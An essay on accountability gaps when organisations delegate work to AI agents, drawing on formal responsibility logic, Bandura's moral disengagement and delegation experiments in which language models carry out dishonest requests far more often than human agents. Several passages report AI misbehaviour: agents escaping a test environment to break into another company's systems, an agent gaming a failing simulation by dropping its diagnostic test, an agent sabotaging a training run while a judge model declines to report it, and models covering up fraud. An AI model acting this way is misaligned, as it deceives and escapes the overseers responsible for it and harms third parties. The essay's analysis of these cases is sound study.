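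Jiang and Naumov's own results concern decisions in which each person acts once, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier choices. Under their strict definition, a person is responsible only if the group broke a rule it ought to have kept and that person could have ensured that the rule was kept, whatever the people after them chose. In symbols, person i is responsible when ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ, where γ is the rule and vᵢ is the choice of the i-th person to act.

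If the wholesaler's managers vote at the same moment, none of them is responsible by this definition, because whichever manager we consider, the other two could have passed both conditions alone. If they instead vote openly in the order finance, IT, operations, then by the operations manager's turn the certificate already has its majority and the vote on the limits is tied at one each. The operations manager could still stop the deployment by voting no on the limits, but votes yes. That makes the operations manager the only person responsible, so there is no longer a responsibility gap.

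But the result depends on the voting order. If the IT manager votes last, the vote on the certificate is tied at one each and the limits already have a majority. The IT manager then votes yes on the certificate, because the developer has one, and under this definition becomes the only person responsible for deploying an agent that the IT manager opposed. The definition identifies who last had the power to stop something, which helps when designing a procedure. But it is a poor account of blame, since nobody should blame the IT manager for an honest answer.

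Having agents decide in sequence does not always prevent a responsibility gap either. Jiang and Naumov give the example of US states where a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The board votes first, and if it refuses, the governor cannot overrule it to save the prisoner. The board could not have guaranteed that the prisoner would live either, because the governor might have refused clemency. If DNA evidence then shows that the prisoner was innocent, nobody is responsible by the strict definition, although the board's refusal was enough to ensure the execution.

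*Higher-Order Responsibility* deals with such cases by asking who is responsible for the gap. The board could have made sure that somebody was responsible by supporting clemency, which would have left the decision to the governor alone. The board therefore has second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair forgot to assign one, nobody is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the gap. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap too.

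They prove that if n people act once each in a fixed order, and some combination of choices would have avoided the harm, then someone is responsible at the n-th order or below, so this search always ends. At the wholesaler, the search would lead from the clerk, who had no time to check, to whoever could have given somebody the time but didn't. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* reaches a similar view without the mathematics, arguing that gaps come from how organisations structure delegation rather than from complexity.

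The proof is of limited use to the wholesaler because it assumes that people know every earlier choice, and the clerk never saw the forged email. It also counts AI agents among those who act, so the "someone" responsible may be software. If the payments agent acts last and could have refused, the agent counts as responsible and there is no gap. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that owners and manufacturers should probably take on the responsibility of artificial agents for now, which is sensible but does not follow from the proof.

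The last difficulty is the practical one of finding gaps. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a procedure for gaps is Π₃-complete, so computer scientists expect the problem to have no efficient general solution. Checking for responsibility at higher orders is harder still. Three yes-or-no choices give eight combinations, but thirty give more than a billion. A large organisation would do better to keep its procedures simple than to search complicated ones for gaps.

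### Does AI add anything to the old problem?

If a company can be responsible without being human, perhaps an AI system can too. List (2021) develops this parallel, noting that both are non-human, goal-directed and able to make a difference to the world. He tentatively concludes that AI systems could qualify as responsible under certain conditions. He thinks a stronger moral status would be worth considering if such systems became conscious, but calls this very hypothetical.

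The parallel between companies and current agents is weakest in how they respond to blame. Neither suffers, so both would fail Sparrow's requirement that a responsible party be able to suffer punishment. But people inside a company can understand a complaint, accept that it is fair, and change what the company does. When the wholesaler's payments agent makes a mistake, people also have to read the complaint and change the agent. A company that handed most of its judgment to AI agents might become more like them in this respect, with fewer people who could recognise that it had done wrong.

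List does not assume that current systems meet the conditions. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his work, summarises his proposal that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if its makers have designed it to be moral, or if somebody has agreed in advance to take on the liability. The reply objects that requiring moral design is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that an agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there is already good reason to hold the group that signs it responsible. That seems right about blame, because an agreement, like an insurance policy, can ensure that the wholesaler pays for its agent's mistakes without making it blameworthy for them.

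Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, goes further and argues that the responsibility gap from AI is not a separate problem. The argument considers three views of what an AI system is:

1. If the system is a moral agent and can be responsible, we should understand it as part of a collective that is responsible, much as List understands a company.
2. If it is a moral agent but cannot be responsible, only the people around it are left, and dividing responsibility among them is the problem of many hands.
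3. If it is neither, the same people are left, with the same problem.

In the journal version, *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) concludes that what we call the AI responsibility gap is always one of these two older problems, and that which one it is depends on how we view the system. Llorca Albareda does think AI adds some things, since people now have to answer for large databases and training criteria, and AI systems affect more of life because there are so many of them.

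This describes the wholesaler well, where most of the difficulty comes from dividing the work among a developer, a manager and two clerks, but it does not cover every case. Suppose one person collects the data, trains a model, and runs it alone to manage her own shop. She tests it carefully, and it still does something harmful that she had no way to foresee. Although she acted alone, it is just as hard to decide whether she is to blame. Llorca Albareda could reply that thousands of strangers wrote the training data, but they took no part in any decision about the shop. So either unpredictability or many hands can leave a gap on its own. An organisation that uses AI agents usually has to deal with both.

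Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein (2025) argue that language models make the problem of many hands worse inside organisations because of the number of parties involved, the levels at which they work and the interactions between them. Suppose the developer releases a new version of its model, the IT department installs it overnight, and the payments manager's instructions, which worked well with the old version, now leave a loophole. The developer improved its product, IT followed its update policy, and the manager had tested the instructions. The mistake comes from the way their actions combined, and someone who examined each person's conduct separately might miss it.

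Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, explains why organisations accept this loss of control. The article is about avatars, software that speaks and acts as a particular person, and it separates control over a process from control over its outcome. People who use an avatar get better results by giving up control over how it produces them. The wholesaler did the same when it stopped telling staff how to match each invoice and asked an agent for 4,000 correct payments a day.

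Constantinescu thinks people can still be responsible for their avatars, depending on how well they understand the technology, how far they have personalised the model, whether they can veto what it does and whether they control the outcome. These conditions are hard for a company to meet. The wholesaler, for example, has a formal veto, but its clerks have no time to use it.

### If the company takes the blame

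A serious objection to blaming companies is that it lets individuals escape blame. This is part of Thompson's worry about collective responsibility, and the payments agent shows how it could happen. Suppose the wholesaler pays the real supplier £48,000 within a week and apologises. The supplier is satisfied, the auditors record a loss, and nobody opens the log, which would show that the payments manager let the agent change bank details a week after the bank's warning. By taking responsibility, the company has removed the main reason to find out what the manager did.

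Pettit makes the opposite point, that if we never blame companies, people who want to escape blame can arrange their work so that harm results from the company's procedures and no individual is at fault. The wholesaler could split each risky decision about its agents among so many people that each had a good excuse.

These arguments are compatible, because blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another. The payments manager can be fully to blame for ignoring the warning while the company is to blame for letting one manager change the agent's permissions unchecked. List's claim is about cases where individual responsibility falls short, so someone has to examine the individuals first. The objection is therefore a good reason to insist on an investigation before accepting a corporate apology, and to have identifiable people inside the company who must answer for its agents, but it is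 a weak reason to think that the company is blameless.

Blaming the company has other limits. A fine may take money from shareholders and lead to junior staff losing their jobs, while the executives who designed the procedure have left. Blaming the company also works only when a single organisation is responsible. The developer, the wholesaler and the bank that sent the money each have a board and policies, but they have no shared procedure for making decisions, so they are not a group agent. If each was reasonably careful and the harm came from how their systems interacted, the problem of many hands returns, with companies in place of people.

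Companies also tend to describe failures as though the software had acted alone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, objects to describing the model as having "went rogue". No person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben concludes that the deployer owns the deployment and the model is a component in it.

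DeBardeleben does not think that holding the deployer liable is enough. When we give a person authority, we rely partly on the fact that misusing it could damage their future. This pressure is often weak or unfair, but it exists before the person acts. An AI agent has no career or reputation to protect, and changing it after an accident is engineering rather than punishment. In his example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening an error tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic test that reveals the fault. Holding the laboratory liable afterwards does not explain what would have kept the agent from taking the shortcut.

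DeBardeleben accepts that liability also works in advance, because a company that expects to pay for its agents' mistakes has a reason to prevent them. But he points out that this expectation affects the agent only through the controls the company builds. A human bookkeeper who receives an oddly worded request to change a supplier's bank details may hesitate because she could lose her job, even if the company has no rule about such requests and nobody has ever mentioned them. An agent may hesitate too if its training has made it cautious. If it hasn't, the wholesaler must have thought of the problem beforehand. Replacing the bookkeeper therefore removes a safeguard that the wholesaler never had to design and may not have known it had.

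Giving agents something to lose would be a risky way to restore that safeguard. DeBardeleben notes that a system that cared about its own future might resist being switched off or hide its mistakes. He recommends instead that the process that proposes an action never be the only one to approve and audit it. The checker must also be different enough to notice what the first process missed. He cites simulated tests by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection chose not to report it. Similarly, if the wholesaler adds a checking agent that runs on the same model as the first and reads the same forged email, the checker is likely to approve the payment.

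## Why would unclear accountability lead people to disengage morally?

A bookkeeper may hesitate over an odd request because she is afraid of losing her job, but many would hesitate even if nobody could find out, because they would think less of themselves afterwards. The psychologist Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that people adopt moral standards as they grow up and refrain from breaking them because they expect to condemn themselves if they do. People can also keep a standard but stop applying it to a particular act, which Bandura calls moral disengagement. For example, a manager may be scrupulous with a neighbour's money but careless with a supplier's.

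People condemn themselves most for harm they see as their own doing. If nobody is clearly accountable for an agent, everyone involved with it can more easily believe that the harm it causes is someone else's doing. Bandura's theory therefore suggests that unclear accountability weakens restraint even in people who have not thought about escaping punishment.

Late payments are a better illustration than the stolen £48,000, because nobody at the wholesaler gained from the theft. The finance director wants the company to hold more cash at the end of the quarter. The payments manager passes the target to the agent, which starts paying the smallest suppliers 60 days late because they are the least likely to sue. One of them, a family firm that makes cardboard boxes, cannot pay its staff.

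### Eight ways to avoid self-condemnation

Bandura describes eight mechanisms. People can reinterpret what they did, their own part in it, its effects, or the victims.

| Mechanism | What the person does | How it might sound at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "Holding on to the cash protects jobs here." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a harmless name | "We're optimising payment timing." |
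| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | "Our competitors pay even later." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Sees the act as the doing of an authority | "Finance set the target." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act across everyone involved | "Five of us signed this off." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm | "Nobody has complained." |
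| Dehumanisation | Stops seeing the victims as people with feelings | "It's only a vendor code." |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | "They should have negotiated better terms." |

Bandura thinks the first three together are the most powerful, because they can turn a harmful act into something to be proud of. They don't depend much on machines, since the manager could say the delay protected jobs whether an agent or a clerk held back the payments.

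Delegation to an agent more plausibly encourages displacement and diffusion of responsibility, and disregard of consequences. Disregard is the simplest of these. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Bandura points out that fewer people obeyed fully when they could see and hear the victim suffering. A clerk who delays the box maker's payment may also have to take the owner's phone calls. If one agent delays the payment and another answers the emails, nobody at the wholesaler hears from the owner.

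Dehumanisation fits less well. Bandura has in mind soldiers who call their enemies savages, which is much more extreme than thinking of a supplier as a row in a spreadsheet. But he does list automation and bureaucracy among the conditions that make people treat one another impersonally.

### Displacing responsibility onto a machine

Milgram told his participants that he took full responsibility for the consequences. Bandura argues that people will do things they would normally reject if a legitimate authority accepts responsibility in this way, because they no longer see themselves as the source of the act. He adds that authorities in ordinary life rarely accept responsibility so openly.

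He also distinguishes two senses of responsibility, duty to a superior and accountability for the effects of one's actions. A person can have a strong sense of duty and feel no accountability. The clerk who stays late to clear the approval queue may be conscientious about the queue and never wonder whether the box maker has been paid. An organisation that judges clerks by the length of the queue encourages this.

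An AI agent is not an authority in Milgram's sense, because it gives no orders and cannot accept responsibility. Milgram's participants also obeyed more when the authority was close and legitimate, and most people do not see invoicing software that way. Using Bandura's theory to explain the excuse "the agent did it" therefore extends the theory, and evidence about obedience to people does not establish that the extension holds.

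The extension is more plausible when a person holds the company that built the agent responsible, rather than the agent itself. For example, a developer might promise accurate payments in its brochure but make the wholesaler responsible for checking them in its contract. The wholesaler's manager could then cite the brochure, and the developer the contract, to show that taking care was the other's job, and each may sincerely believe it.

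### Diffusing responsibility through a process

Bandura describes several ways that sharing an act weakens each person's sense of having done it. Division of labour is the most relevant to offices. When people repeat one small part of a task, their attention shifts from whether the task is right to doing their part efficiently. Bandura's example is a prison guard who strapped the legs of condemned prisoners to the chair at 126 executions and said he "never pulled the trigger".

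Organisations usually divide the work around an agent among several people. At the wholesaler, one team maintains the supplier records, IT installs the agent, the payments manager writes its instructions and the clerks approve its proposals, so paying the box maker late is not part of anyone's job. Approval chains further weaken each person's sense of responsibility, because the clerk can assume that the manager set sensible rules and the manager can assume that a clerk will notice anything wrong.

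Group decisions have a similar effect. In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues gave people the power to punish others for poor work with electric shocks, which the experimenters never delivered. People who decided on the punishment jointly were harsher than those who decided alone. They were harsher still when the experimenters had described the recipients in animal terms.

Bandura also notes that disengagement is easiest for people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. This may be the most important point about agents, because in a traditional payments office someone at the bottom has to release the payment and perhaps explain it to the supplier. When an agent releases the payment, even the most junior person involved is in the middle.

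But people who divide work among a team don't always feel less responsible. The paper *Excuses, excuses* (2025) cites evidence that AI developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role. It argues that they lack a community that would examine their choices, and often a workplace that lets them act on their sense of responsibility. If that is right, some failures that look like disengagement may come from people who care but have nobody to raise their concerns with.

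### Setting a goal and not asking how

Plausible deniability means being able to claim credibly that one neither ordered a wrong nor knew about it. Bandura describes how senior people arrange this by hinting instead of giving orders, and by not asking obvious questions when they would rather not know the answers. He quotes a US secretary of state's instruction to a presidential adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales in the 1980s: "Just tell me what I need to know."

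On Bandura's account, this protects people's self-respect as well as shielding them from public blame if the scheme goes wrong. The finance director who asked for more cash can collect her bonus and sincerely believe she has never harmed a small business, though she might well have refused to sign a letter telling the box maker that its money would be two months late.

A target that specifies a result but no method makes it easy to disengage morally, whether the work is delegated to an autonomous system or to human staff. Insurance Journal's *How People Rationalize Bad Choices* (2019) gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, which pushed employees to sell eight products to each customer, an unrealistic goal that led to massive cheating. In the article, Sean Martin, who studies moral disengagement, advises companies to examine their goals, because unreachable ones make misconduct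 much more likely when they come with large rewards or threats.

A human payments clerk might tell the director that the only way to reach the target is to pay small firms late, and ask whether she wants that. She would then have to decide. An agent may start paying them late without checking with her, unless somebody has instructed it to ask. The wholesaler therefore cannot rely on a reluctant subordinate to raise the problem.

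Agents could also make deniability harder. Bandura notes that investigators who look for records of an illicit order usually find only vague arrangements. An agent needs instructions, which are normally written down, and its deployer can log each step it takes. If the director could have opened a weekly report showing which suppliers the agent paid late, her claim that she didn't know is much less convincing. The claim is most convincing when the company keeps no such report, but someone chose not to keep one.

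ESMT Berlin's *Beyond "bad apples" and "crooked executives"* describes how company leaders tend to blame corporate wrongdoing on a few employees with bad values, while the public suspects orders from the top. This pattern fits neither of these usual explanations, because the box maker can go unpaid even if no employee has bad values and no executive orders it.

### "The agent decided"

Bandura thinks language helps people disengage. He describes an "agentless" style, in which harmful acts seem to be done by nameless forces, and notes that speakers sometimes turn objects into actors. One driver told the police, "The telephone pole was approaching." People who say "the agent decided" to pay the box maker late may be doing something similar, especially if they leave out who set its target.

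According to Bandura, when harmful practices become public, officials often dismiss them as isolated incidents or blame subordinates, whom they portray as misguided or overzealous. Saying that an autonomous system "went rogue" lets officials blame it in the same way, and it is a convenient target because it cannot dispute their account in court or in the press.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming technology for decisions that people make. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, she argues that saying "AI did X" makes the technology look like an unstoppable force, whereas if we say a person built something broken, we know whom to hold accountable. *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines* (Malik, 2023) applies the term to warnings that AI will eliminate jobs, since governments and companies make the decisions about those jobs. It also lists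 the people behind one wrongful imprisonment that began with a facial recognition match, including those who accepted the match without question and those who told a court that it came from a "credible source".

Larry Medsker and Sumit Virmani argue in *AI Matters* (2026) that people deflect responsibility when they mistake a system's ability to work independently for moral agency. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, thinks that the more we humanise these systems, the more easily their makers can avoid responsibility.

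Chowdhury goes too far when she says that "AI isn't doing anything". If an agent chose to delay the box maker's payment and no person specified that step, "the agent chose to delay it" accurately describes the cause. But it is misleading as the only answer to who is responsible. It is just as accurate, though much less comfortable, to say "The agent delayed the payment because we told it to save cash and set no limits".

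These arguments also do not show that the phrases change behaviour. Bandura cites an experiment by Diener and colleagues in which people behaved more cruelly when aggressive acts had harmless names. The experiment supports his general point about euphemism, but the participants were not blaming a machine.

### Evidence from workplaces

Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, reported that children who disengaged more easily felt less guilt at the prospect of doing harm and were more prone to aggression. Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, developed a test for adults, who rate how far they agree with eight statements, one for each mechanism of disengagement. The researchers then ran four studies to see whether the score predicts misconduct.

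| Participants | Misconduct | Link with the disengagement score |
|---|---|---|
| About 240 American undergraduates | Cheating, lying and stealing, which they reported a month after taking the test | Correlation of 0.31 |
| About 250 MBA students | Agreeing, in a case study, to send a client a fraudulent fax on a supervisor's instructions (18% agreed) | Each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds by 2.15 |
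| 225 American undergraduates | Choosing, in an exercise, to blame a team member for a $90,000 error and save their own bonus (11% did) | Each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.93 |
| 141 employees in the southern United States | Seven kinds of unethical behaviour, such as falsifying a receipt, which supervisors and coworkers rated | Correlation of 0.47 with supervisors' ratings and 0.52 with coworkers' |

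A person with an 18% chance of sending the fax would have about a 32% chance if their score were one point higher. Across the four studies, the average correlation between the score and misconduct, corrected for measurement error, was 0.36, so the score accounts for about 13% of the differences in misconduct. An earlier review of other personality measures found a highest correlation of 0.27, for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people ruthlessly. In studies where Moore and colleagues calculated how much the score added to the other measures, it explained a further 3% to 10% of the differences.

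These are respectable results for an eight-question test, but they concern a trait. People who disengage more readily than others also misbehave more, which does not show that unclear accountability makes a given person disengage. Moore and colleagues argue that hierarchies give people opportunities to displace responsibility and that teams give them opportunities to diffuse it. That sounds right, but none of their studies varied how clearly anyone was accountable. The test also has only one question on each of those mechanisms, too few to measure them separately.

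Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, pooled studies of employees and found more moral disengagement where supervisors were abusive and where employees thought office politics was rife. Ethical leadership and fair treatment were relatively weak deterrents. *Leaders matter morally* (2019) also concludes that leaders affect misconduct partly by influencing how employees think about right and wrong. Abusive supervision is different from unclear responsibility, though the two may often occur together.

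In their review, Ogunfowora and colleagues report that euphemistic labelling had a stronger effect on misconduct than diffusion of responsibility did. They suggest that diffusion may matter more in teams, where people can easily blame the group. The teams around an agent may be such a setting, but the involvement of many people is not enough to show that diffusion is the main problem.

### Is disengagement only an excuse?

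A sceptic could accept all these correlations and still think that disengagement doesn't cause misconduct. On this view, the payments manager delays the box maker's money to meet the target, and thinks of the excuse "the agent decided" only when someone asks. People who have often misbehaved would score higher on the test because they have collected more excuses.

In their three student studies, Moore and colleagues partly answer this by measuring the score before the misconduct. But a student who cheated last year could score high this year and cheat again next month without the excuse having caused either act. Moore and colleagues acknowledge research on how unethical acts can trigger disengagement.

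Ogunfowora and colleagues found that people who morally disengage anticipate less guilt before misconduct but feel more guilt and shame afterwards. The link between disengagement and misconduct ran partly through lower anticipated guilt, as Bandura's theory requires. The extra guilt afterwards is weak evidence against the view that disengagement is just a successful excuse, since a successful excuse should leave people feeling less guilty. But it may only mean that these people did worse things, and pooled correlations cannot show what caused what.

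People can invent an excuse after one act and then rely on it before the next. Bandura describes disengagement as gradual, with people growing used to small harms before they commit larger ones. The payments manager may first say "the agent decided" to answer a complaint in January, and by March that excuse may be why nobody checks the list of late payments. This matters more for agents than for rare decisions because an agent repeats the act every day. However, *Withstanding moral disengagement* found that employees who were confident they could regulate their own conduct were less likely to act on their disengagement.

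Alternatively, the manager may never have thought of the late payments as wrong. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft paper, argues that disengagement requires some awareness of a moral problem. The draft suggests that if an agent has learned a person's preferences very well, the person may experience its actions as their own competent decisions and never question them. The draft's predictions are untested, and other researchers allow that disengagement can happen with little awareness. Still, the distinction matters in practice, because showing the manager the box maker's unpaid wage bill may be enough if the manager had not noticed the harm, but not if the manager already has an excuse ready.

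### What an experiment would have to show

An experiment on this question should give people a chance to gain by harming someone, and decide at random whether they would have to do it themselves or could have a machine do it. If unclear accountability leads people to disengage morally, more of them should choose the harm when the machine is available. The gain, the damage to the victim and the risk of getting caught must be the same in both groups. Otherwise people might choose the harm more often with the machine simply because it was safer.

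Participants must know that the machine will cause the harm, or the experiment would measure inattention. To test Bandura's explanation, the researchers would need to show that people who use the machine expect to feel less guilty, and that misconduct falls when something restores their sense that the result is their own doing, even if nobody else will know. A third group should be able to delegate to a human assistant. If people do as much harm through an assistant as through software, the problem is delegation in general, and replacing human assistants with software would not make it worse.

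## Do people behave worse when a machine acts for them?

Experiments on delegation measure what people do, how guilty they feel, and how much others blame them. Delegation can change one of these without changing the others. The payments manager might delay the box maker's money no more often with an agent than without one, but feel less guilty about it, or might feel very guilty and still escape blame.

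### Delegating to another person

Economists have studied how people delegate selfish decisions to other people, which gives a baseline for delegation to machines. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which one person repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone else to decide. Recipients received significantly less when a hired agent decided, and in many cases close to nothing. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) summarises the explanation that the person who delegates feels less responsible, while the person who decides feels they are just carrying out orders.

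Bartling and Fischbacher's own experiment was about blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. One player, the dictator, could split 20 points evenly, with five points each, or unfairly, with nine each for the dictator and a second player and one each for the two others, the receivers. The dictator could also hand the decision to the second player, who then had to make it. One receiver could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players. In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

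| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator delegated to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators who let the second player make the unfair choice lost less than a third as many points to punishment as those who made it themselves. Many dictators seem to have expected this, since 17% delegated when receivers could not punish, compared with 56% when receivers could. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not start punishing delegators more.

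In the Zurich experiment, the option to delegate did not leave receivers worse off. When receivers could punish, 38% of groups ended with the unfair split if the dictator had to decide, and 39% if the dictator could delegate. Delegation mainly changed who took the blame, whereas Hamman and colleagues found that it changed how much receivers got. One likely reason is that people in the earlier study hired agents repeatedly and could look for one who shared little, while the Zurich dictators had to use the second player they were given. An organisation that buys an AI agent is more like the people in the earlier study, because it can choose its agent.

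### Cheating at dice

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied delegation to machines, and measured honesty instead of generosity. They used a standard test in which participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, knowing they would earn one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

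In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 Americans at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to use a machine, a simple program rather than a language model, and they instructed it in different ways:

- **Rules.** For each face of the die, the participant entered the number that the machine should report. To cheat, they had to enter something like "if the roll is 1, report 6".
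- **Training data.** The participant chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. In one set the reports were honest, in another they were sometimes too high, and in the third they were always six. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, so the participant could not be quite sure what the machine would learn.
- **A goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The machine worked out what to report.

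A second study with 801 people was the same, except that those in the machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. The table gives the share of people who were completely honest. For the machine groups in the second study, it counts only those who delegated. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| How the participant reported | Honest participants | Range in the first study | Range in the second study |
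|---|---|---|---|
| In person | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By choosing training data | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By setting a goal | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues expected people who wrote rules to be about as honest as people who reported in person, because a rule that turns a 1 into a 6 is an explicit lie. The rule-writers were less honest, so having a machine make the report seems to matter a little by itself. Vaguer interfaces mattered much more. They let people get the money without stating the lie and plausibly deny lying, perhaps even to themselves. A finance director who asks for more cash at the end of the quarter is in a similar position to someone turning the dial towards profit.

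Köbis and colleagues counted six of the dial's seven settings as cheating, all except "maximize accuracy", so participants who turned it at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the rate observed. But random choice can't be the whole explanation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group cheated as much as possible, whereas random choice would have put only a sixth of them at that end of the dial. The result also held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial.

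Some participants may still have picked a middle setting as a reasonable compromise without thinking of it as a lie. Others may have assumed they were allowed to use any setting the researchers offered. Neither explanation is very reassuring for an organisation, because a manager could just as innocently ask an agent to "balance" cash flow against paying suppliers on time.

People did not seem to seek out the vague interfaces. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate if they could do it by choosing training data or setting a goal, but in the second study about half delegated whichever interface they had. This counts against the idea that people look for a machine to help them avoid responsibility. The finding matters less in an office, where employees usually have to use whatever system the company has bought.

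### Asking a person and asking a language model

Neither of these two studies included a human assistant, so they cannot show whether people would cheat just as much through a colleague.

The third study, by Köbis and colleagues, made this comparison by asking 390 people to report die rolls themselves, to write instructions for a human agent, and to write instructions for a chatbot, in random order. Only one task, picked at random, counted for pay. Participants later said what they had wanted each agent to report. By that measure, about a quarter of the instructions asked for at least some cheating, and requests to the machine were not significantly more dishonest than requests to the human. Independent raters who did not know which agent each instruction was for judged about 40% of the instructions dishonest, but they also saw no difference between the two kinds.

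The fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as tax. The researchers recruited 993 people and analysed 695, after excluding likely bots and people whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. This time people asked for slightly more cheating from machines: on average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%. Köbis and colleagues point out that even two percentage points can add up to a lot of lost tax, but the difference is tiny compared with the effect of the dial.

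When people have to put a request into words, they behave about the same whether a person or a machine will carry it out. Vague instructions seem to cause most of the bad behaviour in the first two studies, and managers can give vague instructions to people too. No participant in these experiments used a dial to instruct a human agent, so it isn't clear how much of the effect, if any, is specific to machines.

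The large difference between people and machines was in what they did with a dishonest request. Köbis and colleagues gave the die instructions to 975 new participants and the tax instructions to 869, and gave both sets to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human agents earned a bonus for reporting what the writer had wanted, so refusing cost them money. Both humans and GPT-4 carried out more than 96% of the honest requests. The Max Planck Institute's summary gives these figures for requests to cheat as much as possible:

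| Task | Human agents who complied | GPT-4's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Human agents complied with 42% of requests for full cheating at dice, and GPT-4 complied with 93%. The same difference appeared when the researchers gave human agents the instructions meant for machines, and vice versa, so the wording did not cause it. Replacing the human agents with GPT-4 would more than double the cheating on these requests, even if nobody became less honest.

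This may be the most important result for organisations, because it does not depend on anyone's conscience weakening. DeBardeleben argued that human employees bring a safeguard their employer never had to design, and the refusals measured here are part of that safeguard. The payments clerk who asks whether the finance director really wants to pay small firms late is one of the people who refuse.

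However, the human agents were strangers who worked online and could earn at most 50 cents by obeying. Milgram's participants obeyed an experimenter they had only just met, and employees, who have more to lose, may obey a manager more readily than these agents obeyed written instructions. The gap between people and machines could therefore be smaller in an office than in the table.

Letting people choose their agent could widen the gap in dishonesty between delegating to machines and delegating to humans. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed people the past die reports of several agents and let them pick one. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Deployers who compare agents on how much money they save, without asking how, could choose dishonest ones by accident.

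### Telling the machine not to

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop language models from cheating. They used four: GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Llama 3.3 from Meta. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating at dice and the others with 98%. The researchers then tried three messages:

- A general message reminded the model that "dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity".
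- A specific message said that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is a form of dishonesty.
- A prohibition told the model that it was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances.

The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, the standing text that a company writes for its model and that users do not normally see, or at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any of the six warnings. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions. A prohibition placed there was also the most effective warning in the tax study. In that study, the other messages at the end of the user's instructions usually worked too, except with Llama, while the specific message in the system prompt made no significant difference.

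Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because a general rule in the system prompt would be far easier to apply across many tasks than a separate prohibition for each. Software can automatically add a message to the end of every instruction, as the researchers' own software did, but deciding what the message should say is harder. The wholesaler could add "never pay a supplier later than its contract allows" to everything the payments manager writes, but only if somebody has thought of late payment as a danger.

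The researchers collected these results in January 2025, and developers have since replaced all four models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the agents that organisations use now. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment with a harsher scenario, in which 16 models were told to protect a company's profits, even by covering up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. The four that resisted were OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

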